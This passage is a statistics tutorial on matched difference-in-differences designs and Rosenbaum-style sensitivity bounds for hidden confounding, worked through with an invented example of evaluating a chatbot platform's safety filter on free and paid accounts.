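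On a platform, losing 40% of accounts in matching would leave few violations to analyze because misuse is rare. At 12 violations per 10,000 account-weeks, 100,000 free accounts commit about 480 violations in four weeks, and about 290 would remain if the loss were random. It probably would not be, because the free accounts that are hardest to match may be new ones that send hundreds of requests in their first week, and these could account for much of the misuse. Without them, the estimate describes the filter's effect on ordinary accounts only. Once the match is final, the analyst can check how serious the problem is by reporting the share of all recorded violations that came from the discarded accounts.

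### Which traits to match on

A covariate is worth matching on if it could make the two groups' misuse change by different amounts. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, define a confounder in this setting as a trait that differs between the groups and is related to the trend in the outcome. If phone users break the rules slightly more often than desktop users, by the same amount every month, the subtraction already removes that gap.

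The safeguard must also be unable to change the traits used for matching. Most studies ensure this by using only traits recorded before the treatment, but matching March pairs to May pairs also requires traits of the May accounts. Keele and colleagues therefore advise matching on traits that the treatment is unlikely to affect. Education was safe to use in their election study because a new registration rule would hardly change how much schooling people had. Platform data include both traits that a safeguard could change and traits that it is unlikely to change.

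| Trait | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Yes | A filter cannot change when somebody opened an account |
| Country at sign-up | Yes | The company recorded it before the change |
| Requests per week before the change | Yes | The filter did not exist yet |
| Requests per week after the change | No | Blocked users may give up, or send more requests as they rephrase |
| Refusals and warnings after the change | No | The filter causes them |

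Matching on current volume is a mistake because it can pair different kinds of users. Suppose some free users sent 50 requests a week in March, and the filter discouraged them so much that they sent 30 in May. Matching on May volume pairs them with paid users who have always sent 30 and may never have been much interested in forbidden requests. The analyst cannot detect the problem from the balance table, because it shows a close match.

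The solution is to measure volume for both samples over a period that ended before the company announced the filter, such as February. Accounts opened after that period have no volume data for it, so the analyst has to leave them out or match them on age and country alone. The same value of a trait can also mean different things in different periods. Inflation probably explains much of the income gap in the election study, so people in the same income bracket in 1972 and 1980 may not have been equally well off. Similarly, 30 requests a week may indicate a heavy user in March and an average one in May if the company doubled its usage limits in between.

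Matching on safe covariates doesn't help if the filter changes who is in the sample. Some blocked users will delete their accounts, so a sample of accounts open in May will not include them. The analyst can avoid this by drawing both samples from a list of accounts that existed before the announcement and recording zero violations for any that their owners later closed. The estimate then includes people who left, but the analyst still can't tell whether they stopped their misuse or moved it elsewhere.

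### Following the same accounts

A platform can usually do something that many surveys cannot, which is to follow the same accounts through both periods. The analyst then needs only one match, between free and paid accounts, on traits recorded before the change. Each matched pair gives

D = (free account's change from March to May) − (paid account's change from March to May).

Following the same accounts across periods removes all permanent differences between them, recorded or not. Quadruples remove such differences only on average, and only if the unrecorded make-up of each group stays the same between samples. Following accounts also avoids losing data in the pair-to-pair match.

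For this design, Keele and colleagues refer readers to Paul Rosenbaum's *Stability in the absence of treatment* (2001), which examines a common argument. If untreated subjects barely change between two measurements, and treated and control subjects behave alike when neither is treated, then a change among the treated subjects looks like an effect of the treatment. Rosenbaum asks how far this is formally correct under several models, including a sensitivity analysis for studies without random assignment. Suppose matched free and paid accounts had equal misuse in March, and by May misuse had halved among the free accounts but not changed among the paid ones. The stability of the paid accounts makes it unlikely that a cause affecting all accounts was responsible, but it doesn't rule out a cause that reached only free accounts, such as a new limit on daily messages.

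Following the same accounts should be the default for most platforms, but an analyst may have reason to use separate samples. The followed group contains no newcomers, and people who misuse a chatbot may often open new accounts, so after three months the group may no longer represent the platform. A company may also delete or anonymize its logs after 30 days, which makes following accounts impossible. If the analyst uses separate samples, no account should appear in both, because the calculations treat the quadruples as independent. Splitting all accounts randomly into two halves and drawing one sample from each would ensure this.

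### Matching on past misuse

Matching accounts on past misuse can bias a difference-in-differences estimate, even though past misuse is probably the best predictor of future misuse. Daw and Hatfield (2018) simulated a treatment with no effect, so any estimate other than zero was an error. When the groups had different outcome levels before the treatment, the unmatched analysis was unbiased, but matching on those levels introduced bias. The bias was larger when the groups started further apart and when the outcome was less strongly correlated from one period to the next.

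The cause is regression to the mean. Take an invented set of accounts that break the rules often. Free accounts average 4 violations a month and paid accounts average 2, and neither average would change without the safeguard. The reliability of a month's count is 0.5, which means that half of the variation among accounts in the same group reflects lasting differences between them and the other half is chance. To make the groups alike, the analyst keeps only accounts with 3 violations in March. That is a low count for free accounts, so many of those selected had an unusually quiet month, while many of the selected paid accounts had an unusually bad one. The expected count in a later month is

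group mean + reliability × (March count − group mean).

For the free accounts this is 4 + 0.5 × (3 − 4) = 3.5, and for the paid accounts it is 2 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 2.5. The difference-in-differences estimate is then (3.5 − 3) − (2.5 − 3) = +1, so a safeguard with no effect appears to add one violation per account per month. Without matching, the estimate would be (4 − 4) − (2 − 2) = 0, which is correct.

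The error is still +1 if we keep all the free accounts and match each one to a paid account with the same March count. Both groups then average 4 in March, but the free accounts stay at 4 while the paid accounts fall to 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3.

The error changes sign if the treated group has the lower mean. Suppose the company tries the filter on paid accounts first, and the treated mean is 2 and the control mean is 4. If accounts are matched at 3 violations per month, the treated accounts then fall to an average of 2.5 and the controls rise to 3.5, so a filter with no effect appears to prevent one violation per account per month. A company that tests a new filter on the customers who misuse its product least, and matches on past misuse, could easily report a false reduction.

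Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, worked out when matching on past outcomes is still worthwhile. In their model, misuse depends on a stable trait that nobody records, such as a user's determination to get forbidden material, plus chance. The trait's influence on misuse may change over time, which breaks parallel trends. Call the difference between the groups' average misuse before the change the earlier gap, and the difference there would have been afterwards without the safeguard the later gap. If r is the reliability and there are no other covariates,

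bias without matching = later gap − earlier gap

bias with matching = (1 − r) × later gap.

Matching on past misuse does at least as well as not matching when

r ≥ 1 − |1 − s|, where s = earlier gap ÷ later gap.

Under parallel trends, the two gaps are equal and s is 1, so matching can only add bias unless reliability is perfect. The biases below use the example's earlier gap of 2 and reliability of 0.5.

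| Later gap | s | Bias without matching | Bias with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

Whether to match therefore depends on how badly parallel trends fails, and nobody can observe the later gap directly. Ham and Miratrix suggest estimating r and s from the control group, which requires at least two earlier periods and the assumption that the hidden trait's influence was stable between the last two. They tried this on a study of how a head teacher's departure affected mathematics scores in Missouri schools. With six earlier years of scores, r was 0.937, just above the threshold of 0.936 for matching on past scores. Doing so reduced the bias by an estimated 0.003, while matching on ordinary covariates such as enrolment and pupils' poverty reduced it by 0.012. For comparison, the original study had estimated the effect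 at −0.035.

An account's monthly violations are likely to be a far less reliable measure than a school's average score. At 12 violations per 10,000 account-weeks, the average free account commits 0.0048 violations in four weeks. Suppose accounts' underlying rates vary widely, with a standard deviation five times that average (0.024), and violations otherwise occur at random. The reliability is then 0.024² ÷ (0.024² + 0.0048), or about 0.11. Ham and Miratrix show that using more periods raises reliability, from 0.5 with one period to 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three, if the trait's influence stays constant. By the same formula, twelve four-week periods would raise 0.11 to about 0.59, which is still low enough for matching to make the estimate worse if trends are nearly parallel.

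Daw and Hatfield found the same problem with any covariate that changes over time, so it can also arise with past request volume. A six-month average of requests is therefore a better covariate than a single month's requests. Ham and Miratrix advise always matching on stable covariates such as country, although this can occasionally increase bias if errors from recorded and unrecorded traits had been cancelling out.

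The advice so far assumes that the groups differ in lasting ways. It changes if the company chose accounts because of their recent misuse, a case that Ham and Miratrix leave aside. Garrido, a health-policy researcher who has summarized the dispute, explains that some simulations favoured matching on past outcomes because their treated units came from a single population and were selected on those outcomes. Suppose all accounts come from one population with a mean of 2 and a reliability of 0.5, and moderators put the filter on some of the accounts that had 4 violations in March. Those accounts will average 3 in May even if the filter does nothing. Comparing them with all other accounts, which stay at about 2, would then show a false reduction of 1. Matching them to accounts that also had 4 violations in March but happened not to get the filter would correctly show no effect. If the filter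 went to every account with 4 or more violations, there are no such accounts to match.

An analyst who does match on past misuse cannot confirm that choice by checking whether the matched groups moved together before the change. According to *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019), this check does not reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful matching, and researchers should report both the matched and unmatched estimates. Under parallel trends, Ham and Miratrix's formulas imply that the two estimates should differ by about (1 − r) × earlier gap, which is 1 in the invented example. A difference close to that figure suggests that regression to the mean caused it and that the unmatched estimate is better.

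## Calculating how strong a hidden confounder must be

Matching makes free and paid accounts alike only on the traits a platform records. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor linked to both who received the safeguard and how misuse would have changed without it. On the invented platform, being a student could be a hidden confounder, since students mostly use free accounts and stop asking for ghost-written coursework when term ends.

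In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced a way to calculate, for matched pairs, how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. Keele and colleagues extended the method to difference-in-differences.

### The bound for ordinary pairs

Each pair contains one free and one paid account, matched on the logged covariates and compared only after the change. If the logs contain everything relevant, each account in a pair has a probability of 1/2 of being the free one. If only one belongs to a student, which the logs don't record, the probabilities are unequal, and Rosenbaum's model limits how unequal they can be.

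The model uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden confounder may multiply the odds of being treated for one of two matched units. If π₁ and π₂ are the two accounts' probabilities of being treated,

1/Γ ≤ r ≤ Γ, where r = [π₁(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₂(1 − π₁)].

Exactly one account in each pair is treated. The chance that it is the first one is π₁(1 − π₂) ÷ [π₁(1 − π₂) + π₂(1 − π₁)], which simplifies to r/(1 + r). Therefore

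1/(1 + Γ) ≤ chance that the first account is the treated one ≤ Γ/(1 + Γ).

At Γ = 1 both limits are 1/2, as in a randomized experiment. At Γ = 2 the chance can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

The next step is to test the sharp null hypothesis that the safeguard changed no unit's outcome. Under this hypothesis, each account in a pair would have behaved the same way whether or not it had the new filter. Suppose the outcome is whether an account misused the system. Pairs in which both accounts did so, or neither did, provide no evidence about the filter's effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one account misused the system, and counts how often it was the free account and how often it was the paid one.

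Suppose there are ten discordant pairs and the paid account is the misuser in nine. If the filter has no effect and Γ is 1, the probability of nine or more such pairs is 0.011, the same as getting at least nine heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. At Γ = 2, a hidden confounder could give every pair a 2/3 chance of pointing towards a reduction, which raises the probability to 0.104. This is the worst-case p-value, the largest that hidden confounding within the bound could produce. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (Heng and Small, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to raise Γ gradually and record the worst-case p-value at each step. The changepoint Γ is the smallest value at which the effect stops being statistically significant. In this example it is about 1.54 at the 5% threshold.

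A classic study of smoking provides a benchmark. It paired 36,975 smokers with similar non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one person had lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. The changepoint is almost 5.5, so a hidden trait would have had to make one person's odds of smoking more than five times another's to explain the result.

The calculation is this easy only for matched pairs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the theory "most elegant" for one-to-one matching and notes that it works best for the sharp null hypothesis. *Tilted sensitivity analysis in matched observational studies* (2025) reports that if each treated unit has several controls, an exact search for the worst case becomes impractical as the number of matched sets grows. A platform with many more free accounts than paid ones might match several free accounts to each paid one, and would then need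 different software.

### Why difference-in-differences uses Γ²

Keele and colleagues start from a model of what the four accounts in a matched quadruple would have done without the new filter:

free, March = μ + β + ε₁

paid, March = μ + ε₂

free, May = μ + β + α + ε₃

paid, May = μ + α + ε₄.

Here μ is a level shared by all four accounts, β is the lasting gap between free and paid accounts, and α is the change over time that affects both. Each ε is whatever else influences that account. If the filter does nothing, the difference-in-differences contrast for the quadruple is

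D = (ε₃ − ε₄) − (ε₁ − ε₂).

α and β cancel out, even if they differ between quadruples. If only matched traits and chance influence the ε terms, D is as likely to be positive as negative. A hidden confounder can make one sign more likely than the other, and the analysis has to limit how much more likely.

With ordinary pairs, this meant asking what would have happened if the other account had been the treated one. With quadruples there are two pairs, and the analyst could imagine swapping the labels "free" and "paid" in either or both. Only the double swap gives a usable answer. In the quadruple from the matching example, the free accounts had 2 violations in March and 1 in May, the paid accounts had 1 in each month, and D was −1. After subtracting the unknown gap β, the free account's excess over the paid one is 1 − β in March and −β in May. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of an excess,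 so the possible contrasts are:

| Labels swapped | May excess | March excess | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −β | 1 − β | −1 |
| Both months | β | β − 1 | +1 |
| May only | β | 1 − β | 2β − 1 |
| March only | −β | β − 1 | 1 − 2β |

If the analyst swaps only one month, the answer depends on β, which nobody knows. Keele and colleagues therefore compare the actual labels only with the labels after a double swap, which means they condition on the two pairs moving together.

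That restriction leads to the square. Within the March pair, a hidden confounder can make the actual labels at most Γ times as likely as the swapped ones, and it can do the same within the May pair. The actual labels for the whole quadruple can therefore be up to Γ × Γ times as likely as the double swap, and

1/(1 + Γ²) ≤ chance of the actual labels ≤ Γ²/(1 + Γ²).

At Γ = 1.5 the upper limit is 0.69, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary pair. The analyst calculates D for every quadruple and enters these contrasts into standard software for matched pairs, with Γ² in place of Γ (2.25 to test Γ = 1.5). If the software gives a changepoint of 2.25, the changepoint for the difference-in-differences is its square root, 1.5.

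Keele and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that difference-in-differences is more fragile than a simple comparison of free and paid accounts in May, because Γ = 1 means something different in each design. In the simple comparison, it means that matched free and paid accounts would have misused the system equally often without the new filter. In difference-in-differences, it allows a lasting gap of any size between the two groups. In the invented data, free accounts had twice the misuse rate of paid accounts before the filter existed, so a high changepoint for the May comparison alone would be weak evidence of the filter's effect.

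### Why followed accounts need only Γ

Γ is squared because each quadruple has two assignments, one for the March pair and one for the May pair. If the platform follows the same accounts through both months, a matched pair has only one assignment, because the account that was free in March is still the free account in May. Swapping the two accounts' labels reverses the sign of the whole contrast. A hidden confounder therefore contributes only one factor of Γ, the limit is Γ/(1 + Γ), and the analyst enters Γ itself, so a reported changepoint of 2.25 means Γ = 2.25.

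This follows from Keele and colleagues' reasoning, although they derived their result for different units in each period. Rosenbaum's 2001 paper deals with units measured twice, but its sensitivity model is more general than a filter introduced on a set date requires. The model covers treatments assigned nonrandomly both to subjects and to places or times within a subject. An account could not have received the new filter in March and the old one in May, so the only assignment left to consider here is which of the two accounts got the new filter.

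Matched difference-in-differences cancels out permanent differences between the groups, so the result can be biased only by a hidden trait that is linked to changes in misuse, such as being a student.

### Splitting Γ into two strengths

It is hard to judge from experience whether a Γ of 1.5 is large. Amplification restates a single Γ as pairs of numbers, Λ (lambda) for the confounder's link to treatment and Δ (delta) for its link to the outcome. Λ is the largest factor by which the confounder multiplies the odds that an account is the treated one. For a yes-or-no outcome, Δ is the largest factor by which it multiplies an account's odds of misuse. For other outcomes, Δ describes how far the confounder tilts the odds that a contrast is positive rather than negative. For difference-in-differences,

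Γ² = (Λ²Δ² + 1) ÷ (Λ² + Δ²).

The formula combines two chances. The labels in a quadruple fall the way the confounder favours with a probability of up to Λ²/(1 + Λ²), and the outcomes do so with a probability of up to Δ²/(1 + Δ²). The quadruple then points towards a false reduction if both happen or if neither does. With Λ = 3 and Δ = √7 ≈ 2.65, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.875, and the combined chance is

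0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80.

That is the same as Γ²/(1 + Γ²) at Γ = 2, so the three numbers fit together. To find Δ from the other two, the formula becomes

Δ² = (Γ²Λ² − 1) ÷ (Λ² − Γ²),

which at Γ = 2 and Λ = 3 gives (36 − 1) ÷ (9 − 4) = 7. Neither Λ nor Δ can be as low as Γ. A confounder that only just exceeds Γ in its link to treatment must predict the outcome almost perfectly.

For ordinary pairs, Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber had published a different formula in 2009:

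Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) ÷ (Λ + Δ).

At Γ = 2 and Λ = 3, the formula for pairs gives Δ = 5, but the correct value for difference-in-differences is 2.65. A confounder with the same link to treatment can bias difference-in-differences by the same amount with a weaker link to the outcome, because it can act in both months. An analyst who enters the changepoint directly into software written for pairs would therefore make the result look more robust than it is. Entering the squares, Γ² = 4 and Λ² = 9, gives 7, and the square root of 7 is the correct Δ.

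The worst case also requires the confounder's link to either free accounts or misuse to reverse direction between March and May. If students are always more likely than other people to have free accounts and to misuse the chatbot, much of the bias cancels between the two months. The link to misuse would reverse if students misused the chatbot more than other people during term and less once term was over, while remaining more likely to have free accounts throughout. Keele and colleagues show that ruling out such reversals gives tighter bounds. By their formula, with Λ = 3 and Δ = 2.65, a confounder that works in the same direction and with the same strength in both months can raise the chance of a false reduction only to about 0.61, instead of 0.80. The remaining bias comes mainly from quadruples whose accounts differ on the trait in one month but not the other.

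An analyst who uses the tighter bound needs a reason to believe that the confounder is steady, and there is no such reason for students in a study that runs past the end of term.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

A model that adds μ, β and α doesn't work for outcomes that can only be 0 or 1, because an account with a 1% chance of misuse can't have that chance reduced by two percentage points. Keele and colleagues instead add the same terms on the log-odds scale. A lasting gap then means that free accounts' odds of misuse are a fixed multiple of paid accounts' odds. When misuse is rare, this is close to assuming that both groups would have changed by the same proportion rather than the same amount.

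To remove the unknown terms, the test compares each quadruple only with arrangements that have the same number of misusers in March, in May and among the free accounts. Most quadruples have no other arrangement with the same totals. For example, if the free account in March is the only misuser, no other arrangement is possible, so the quadruple gives no evidence about the filter.

An alternative exists only if both pairs are discordant and in opposite ways. Either the free account is the misuser in March and the paid account in May (D = −2, which favours a reduction), or the reverse (D = +2). With no effect and no hidden confounder, the odds of misuse multiply as follows:

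free in March, paid in May: exp(μ + β) × exp(μ + α)

paid in March, free in May: exp(μ) × exp(μ + β + α).

The two products are equal for any values of μ, α and β. The test can therefore treat each informative quadruple as a fair coin flip when Γ = 1, and as a flip whose probability of heads is at most Γ²/(1 + Γ²) when Γ > 1. This is the same calculation as in McNemar's test, with Γ² in place of Γ.

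The drawback is how few quadruples count. If all four accounts have the same probability p of misuse and act independently, the share of informative quadruples is

2p²(1 − p)².

| Misuse probability p | Informative quadruples | Quadruples needed for 400 informative ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 per million | 200 million |
| 0.01 | 196 per million | 2 million |
| 0.05 | 4.5 per thousand | 89,000 |

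The invented platform is far too small for this test. Its 200,000 paid accounts are enough for at most 100,000 quadruples if half of them go into each month's sample. Before the filter, free accounts averaged 0.0048 violations in four weeks and paid accounts averaged 0.0024. If those rates continued, only about two of the 100,000 quadruples would be informative, even if no account committed more than one violation.

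One remedy is to restrict the study to a high-risk segment, such as accounts with earlier warnings. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.05 multiplies the informative share by more than 2,000. The analyst should choose the segment from records that end well before March, so that chance peaks in misuse have mostly faded before the measurements begin. The result then applies only to that segment. A longer measurement period also helps because it raises p, and doubling p roughly quadruples the share when misuse is rare.

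Another remedy is to count violations per account instead of recording a yes or no. The analyst can then use Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the contrasts by size and gives larger ones more weight. Every quadruple with a nonzero D contributes, or about 4 per thousand at p = 0.001. But this brings back the additive model, which fits poorly if nearly every account has zero violations. Counts work better for heavily used accounts or for frequent minor violations.

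Keele and colleagues also discuss an alternative that Zhang and colleagues published in 2011, and consider it sensible when too few quadruples are informative. It assumes that the lasting gap between free and paid accounts, on the log-odds scale, is the same in every quadruple. The analyst then holds fixed only the overall number of free misusers, not the number in each quadruple, and a discordant pair can count even if the other pair in its quadruple is not discordant. On the invented platform, the analysis could use roughly 720 discordant pairs in March and 480 in May, instead of two informative quadruples. However, the assumption fails if, for example, free and paid users differ much more among new accounts than among old ones.

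### An example with 400 informative quadruples

Now suppose a much larger platform has 400 informative quadruples, and 240 of them favour a reduction in misuse. Let q = Γ²/(1 + Γ²) be the worst-case chance that a quadruple favours a reduction even though the filter does nothing. In that worst case, the number of quadruples favouring a reduction has a mean of 400q and a standard deviation of √(400q(1 − q)). By the normal approximation, a count is significant at the one-sided 5% level if it is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

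At Γ = 1, q is 0.5, the expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 10. The observed 240 is four standard deviations above that, which would be very strong evidence in a randomized experiment. The changepoint is where the distance shrinks to 1.645:

(240 − 400q) ÷ √(400q(1 − q)) = 1.645.

Solving for q gives 0.559, so Γ² = 0.559 ÷ 0.441 = 1.27 and Γ ≈ 1.13. With 300 quadruples favouring a reduction, the same equation gives q = 0.713, Γ² = 2.48 and Γ ≈ 1.58.

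| Γ | Expected number in the worst case | Worst-case p-value, 240 of 400 | Worst-case p-value, 300 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 200 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1.10 | 219 | 0.017 | below 0.001 |
| 1.20 | 236 | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| 1.50 | 277 | above 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 1.60 | 288 | above 0.99 | 0.085 |

Amplification makes the difference between the two results easier to judge. Suppose the hidden confounder is being a student, and that it doubles the odds of having a free account (Λ = 2). With 240 favourable quadruples,

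Δ² = (1.27 × 4 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1.27) = 1.49,

so Δ is about 1.22. Students' odds of misuse would need to be only 22% higher than other people's in March and lower by the same factor in May. That is easy to believe of a chatbot that writes essays, so the result is weak evidence for the filter despite its tiny p-value at Γ = 1. With 300 favourable quadruples, Δ would have to be about 2.4. Students would need more than twice other people's odds of misuse during term and less than half after it, which is possible for coursework but unlikely for, say, requests for malware.

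If the 400 contrasts came from pairs of followed accounts and their signs split the same way, the changepoints would be 1.27 and 2.48, because the analyst would not take the square root.

At the changepoint of Γ = 1.13, we can no longer rule out that the filter did nothing and a confounder of that strength produced the apparent reduction. The changepoint doesn't measure how much confounding there is, so the filter may still have caused the whole reduction.

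### Sick pay in Germany

The results of the two applications in Keele and colleagues' paper were both fragile. In the German study, the reform cut sick pay for the first six weeks of illness from 100% to 80% of wages. The control group was the exempt unionized workers, who had disputed the cut in court, and the outcome was days absent per worker.

Across 331 matched quadruples, the average contrast was −2.3 days, which suggests that less generous pay reduced workers' time off by just over two days. The evidence was inconclusive even without allowing for hidden confounding. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.057 for the sharp null hypothesis, and the p-value for the hypothesis that the average effect was zero was 0.132. Assuming the effect was the same for everyone, the signed-rank estimate was −2.0 days, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to +0.5.

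A result that isn't significant at Γ = 1 has no useful changepoint, so Keele and colleagues instead calculated the range of estimates that hidden confounding could produce at each Γ. At Γ = 1.11, the estimates ranged from no reduction to a reduction of 4.1 days. A trait that doubled the odds of being in the treated group could bring the estimate to zero with a Δ of only about 1.19.

Absences fell among the workers whose pay was cut but rose among the unionized workers, whom the reform did not affect. This was visible before any of these calculations, and Keele and colleagues took it as a sign that the groups did not share a common trend. Part of the −2.3 days therefore came from the rise among the unionized workers.

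### Election-day registration in Wisconsin

Wisconsin introduced election-day voter registration in 1976. The outcome was survey-reported turnout in the 1972 and 1980 presidential elections. Across the 938 quadruples, the difference-in-differences estimate was an increase of 10.3 percentage points relative to neighbouring Illinois, with a conventional p-value below 0.001.

Whether somebody voted is a yes-or-no outcome, so the sensitivity analysis used McNemar's test on the informative quadruples. At Γ = 1 its p-value was 0.018, much weaker evidence than the conventional test gave. Keele and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the conventional test understates statistical uncertainty. The loss of data probably matters too. If all four people in a quadruple have the same probability of voting, at most one quadruple in eight is informative (when that probability is 0.5), or about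 117 of the 938.

At Γ ≈ 1.05, the one-sided p-value reached 0.051, so a hidden confounder that changed the odds of living in Wisconsin rather than Illinois by 5% in each period could overturn the conclusion. With Λ = 2, the confounder would need to change the odds of voting by about 8 or 9%. Keele and colleagues suggest that voter mobilization campaigns could plausibly be such a confounder, if they were stronger in Illinois in 1972 and in Wisconsin in 1980. Difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of this kind of reversal. The explanation also fits the data, since turnout fell sharply in Illinois and rose in Wisconsin.

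Keele and colleagues point out that Wisconsin and Minnesota already had high turnout and that their legislatures adopted election-day registration to maximize it, so the law was not a random event. A company that tightens a filter where it most wants to reduce misuse is in a similar position, and may well be taking other measures there too.

### Average effects

Rejecting the sharp null hypothesis shows only that the safeguard affected at least one account. A company usually wants to know the average effect, and the effect on misuse will vary across accounts because a filter does nothing to the many that never send forbidden requests.

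Colin Fogarty developed a sensitivity analysis for the average effect in matched pairs. It divides the estimate by its standard error before comparing it with the worst case, which keeps the test valid in large samples even if effects differ between units. Keele and colleagues show that the method also works for quadruples if the analyst applies it to the contrasts D and again runs it at Γ². For example, to test whether the average effect is −2 violations, the analyst adds 2 to every contrast and tests whether the new average is zero. In the German study, this method gave a worst-case one-sided p-value of 0.075 at Γ = 1.01.

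This method has three limitations for misuse data. First, the average covers both accounts in each May pair, so it includes the effect that the new filter would have had on the paid account. This differs from the average effect on the treated group if free and paid users would respond differently. Second, averages are unreliable when a few accounts commit hundreds of violations each, which is why Keele and colleagues also used the signed-rank test for days of absence. Third, the extension does not cover yes-or-no outcomes, which they leave to future research. An analyst who records only whether each account misused the system can therefore test for an effect, but can't use this method to bound its average size.

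For ordinary matched designs, Heng and colleagues cite a later method by Su and Li (2024) for studying quantiles of individual effects. It suits questions such as whether the filter reduced violations for at least a tenth of accounts, and a handful of extreme accounts would not dominate the answer.

### When a single Γ is too pessimistic

These calculations all assume that the hidden confounder could be at its strongest in every matched set. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) explains that this makes a study look more fragile than it is if extreme confounding is rare. It proposes limiting the confounding in most sets and leaving it unlimited in the rest. This could suit a platform where a few organized groups open free accounts for misuse, while most people choose a plan for ordinary reasons.

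Heng and Small showed that the standard method can overstate the worst-case p-value when the hidden confounder interacts with a recorded trait. Suppose being a student triples the odds of having a free account in a country where students pay full price, but raises them by only 20% in a country with a student discount. The standard method would use Γ = 3 in both countries. Their sharper bound uses 3 in the first and 1.2 in the second, which gives a smaller worst-case p-value. The logs do not record who is a student, so the analyst needs outside knowledge, such as a survey of users, to compare the countries.

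## Interpreting the bound with large samples and group-wide rollouts

A large platform can analyze millions of accounts, and with that much data even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Suppose a million informative quadruples split 51% to 49% in favour of a reduction in misuse. At Γ = 1, the count is 20 standard deviations above the count expected by chance. The p-value is practically zero, but a hidden confounder with a Γ of only 1.02 could still explain the result.

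More data reduce random error but not hidden bias, so bias dominates the analysis in large samples (Rosenbaum 2004, *Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies*). As the sample grows, the changepoint Γ approaches a fixed value, which Rosenbaum called the design sensitivity.

### The ceiling on Γ

In the example with 400 informative quadruples, either 240 (60%) or 300 (75%) favoured a reduction. If the sample grows and the share p stays the same, the changepoint approaches the Γ at which a hidden confounder alone would produce that share in the worst case:

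Γ² ÷ (1 + Γ²) = p, which gives Γ = √(p ÷ (1 − p)).

| Informative quadruples | Changepoint Γ if 60% favour a reduction | Changepoint Γ if 75% favour a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| 4,000 | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| 40,000 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| No limit | 1.22 | 1.73 |

Near the ceiling, a small increase in Γ changes the conclusion. With four million informative quadruples and a 60% share, the worst-case p-value rises from almost 0 at Γ = 1.22 to almost 1 at Γ = 1.23.

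Rosenbaum defined design sensitivity for a study with a real effect and no hidden bias so that researchers could compare designs before collecting data. But a hidden bias that produced the same 60% share would give the same ceiling, so a changepoint close to the ceiling doesn't show that the filter works.

The height of the ceiling depends on how much misuse the filter prevents. If misuse is rare and the filter has the same proportional effect on every account, the odds that an informative quadruple favours a reduction are

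(free rate in March × paid rate in May) ÷ (paid rate in March × free rate in May).

With the invented platform's rates, this is (12 × 5) ÷ (6 × 7) = 1.43. The ceiling is the square root of that, about 1.20, however many accounts the platform has. The same calculation gives the ceiling for filters of different strengths:

| Misuse the filter prevents | Informative quadruples that favour a reduction | Ceiling on Γ |
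|---|---|---|
| One third | 60% | 1.22 |
| Half | 67% | 1.41 |
| Two thirds | 75% | 1.73 |
| Three quarters | 80% | 2.00 |

Consistency matters as well as size. Hansen, Rosenbaum and Small (2014), in *Clustered Treatment Assignments and Sensitivity to Unmeasured Biases in Observational Studies*, give a formula that also covers outcomes such as the number of violations. For a test that uses the average contrast between matched pairs, the design sensitivity is

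(η + λ) ÷ (η − λ),

where λ is the average reduction and η is the average size of the contrasts, ignoring their signs. For quadruples, the result is Γ², so the analyst takes its square root. Suppose the average reduction is 1 violation and the average size of the contrasts is 5. The formula gives 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, and the ceiling on Γ is 1.22. If the contrasts vary less, so that their average size is 2.5, the same average reduction gives 3.5 ÷ 1.5 = 2.33 and a ceiling of 1.53.

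An analyst close to the ceiling therefore gains more from a better outcome measure than from more logs. Suppose 200 of the 400 informative quadruples involve malware requests, which the filter targets, and 200 involve spam, which it doesn't. If 140 of the malware quadruples and 100 of the spam quadruples favour a reduction, the total is 240, as before. Analyzing malware alone uses half the data but raises the changepoint from 1.13 to 1.35 and the ceiling from 1.22 to 1.53. The analyst has to choose the outcome before seeing the results, for the same reason as with matching.

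Combining several outcomes that the treatment should affect can also help. In a numerical example by Rosenbaum, a treatment affects three partly correlated outcomes equally, and the design sensitivity is 3.48 if the test combines them and 2.82 if it uses only one. However, Frazier, Heng and Zhou (2026) warn in *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* that different outcomes may have different hidden confounders, and that using a single Γ for all of them may then make the conclusion look more robust than it is. On a chatbot, for example, the end of term might affect requests for coursework while news of a jailbreak affects requests for malware.

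### Why a Γ from one design doesn't compare with a Γ from another

Γ = 1 allows a lasting gap between the groups in difference-in-differences, but not in a comparison of free and paid accounts in May alone. A changepoint of 2.25 from the May comparison is therefore not clearly better than one of 1.5 from difference-in-differences. Keele and colleagues, who use these two numbers as an illustration, explain that the 2.25 is better only if difference-in-differences was unnecessary, which the data cannot establish.

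Suppose the company instead gives the filter to paid accounts, and the filter has no effect. Paid accounts have 6 violations per 10,000 account-weeks in both months, and free accounts have 12. In about two thirds of the discordant pairs in May, the free account is the one with the violation, so the filter appears to work. As the sample grows, the changepoint for the May comparison approaches 2. In the difference-in-differences comparison, the quadruples split evenly, so the result isn't significant even at Γ = 1.

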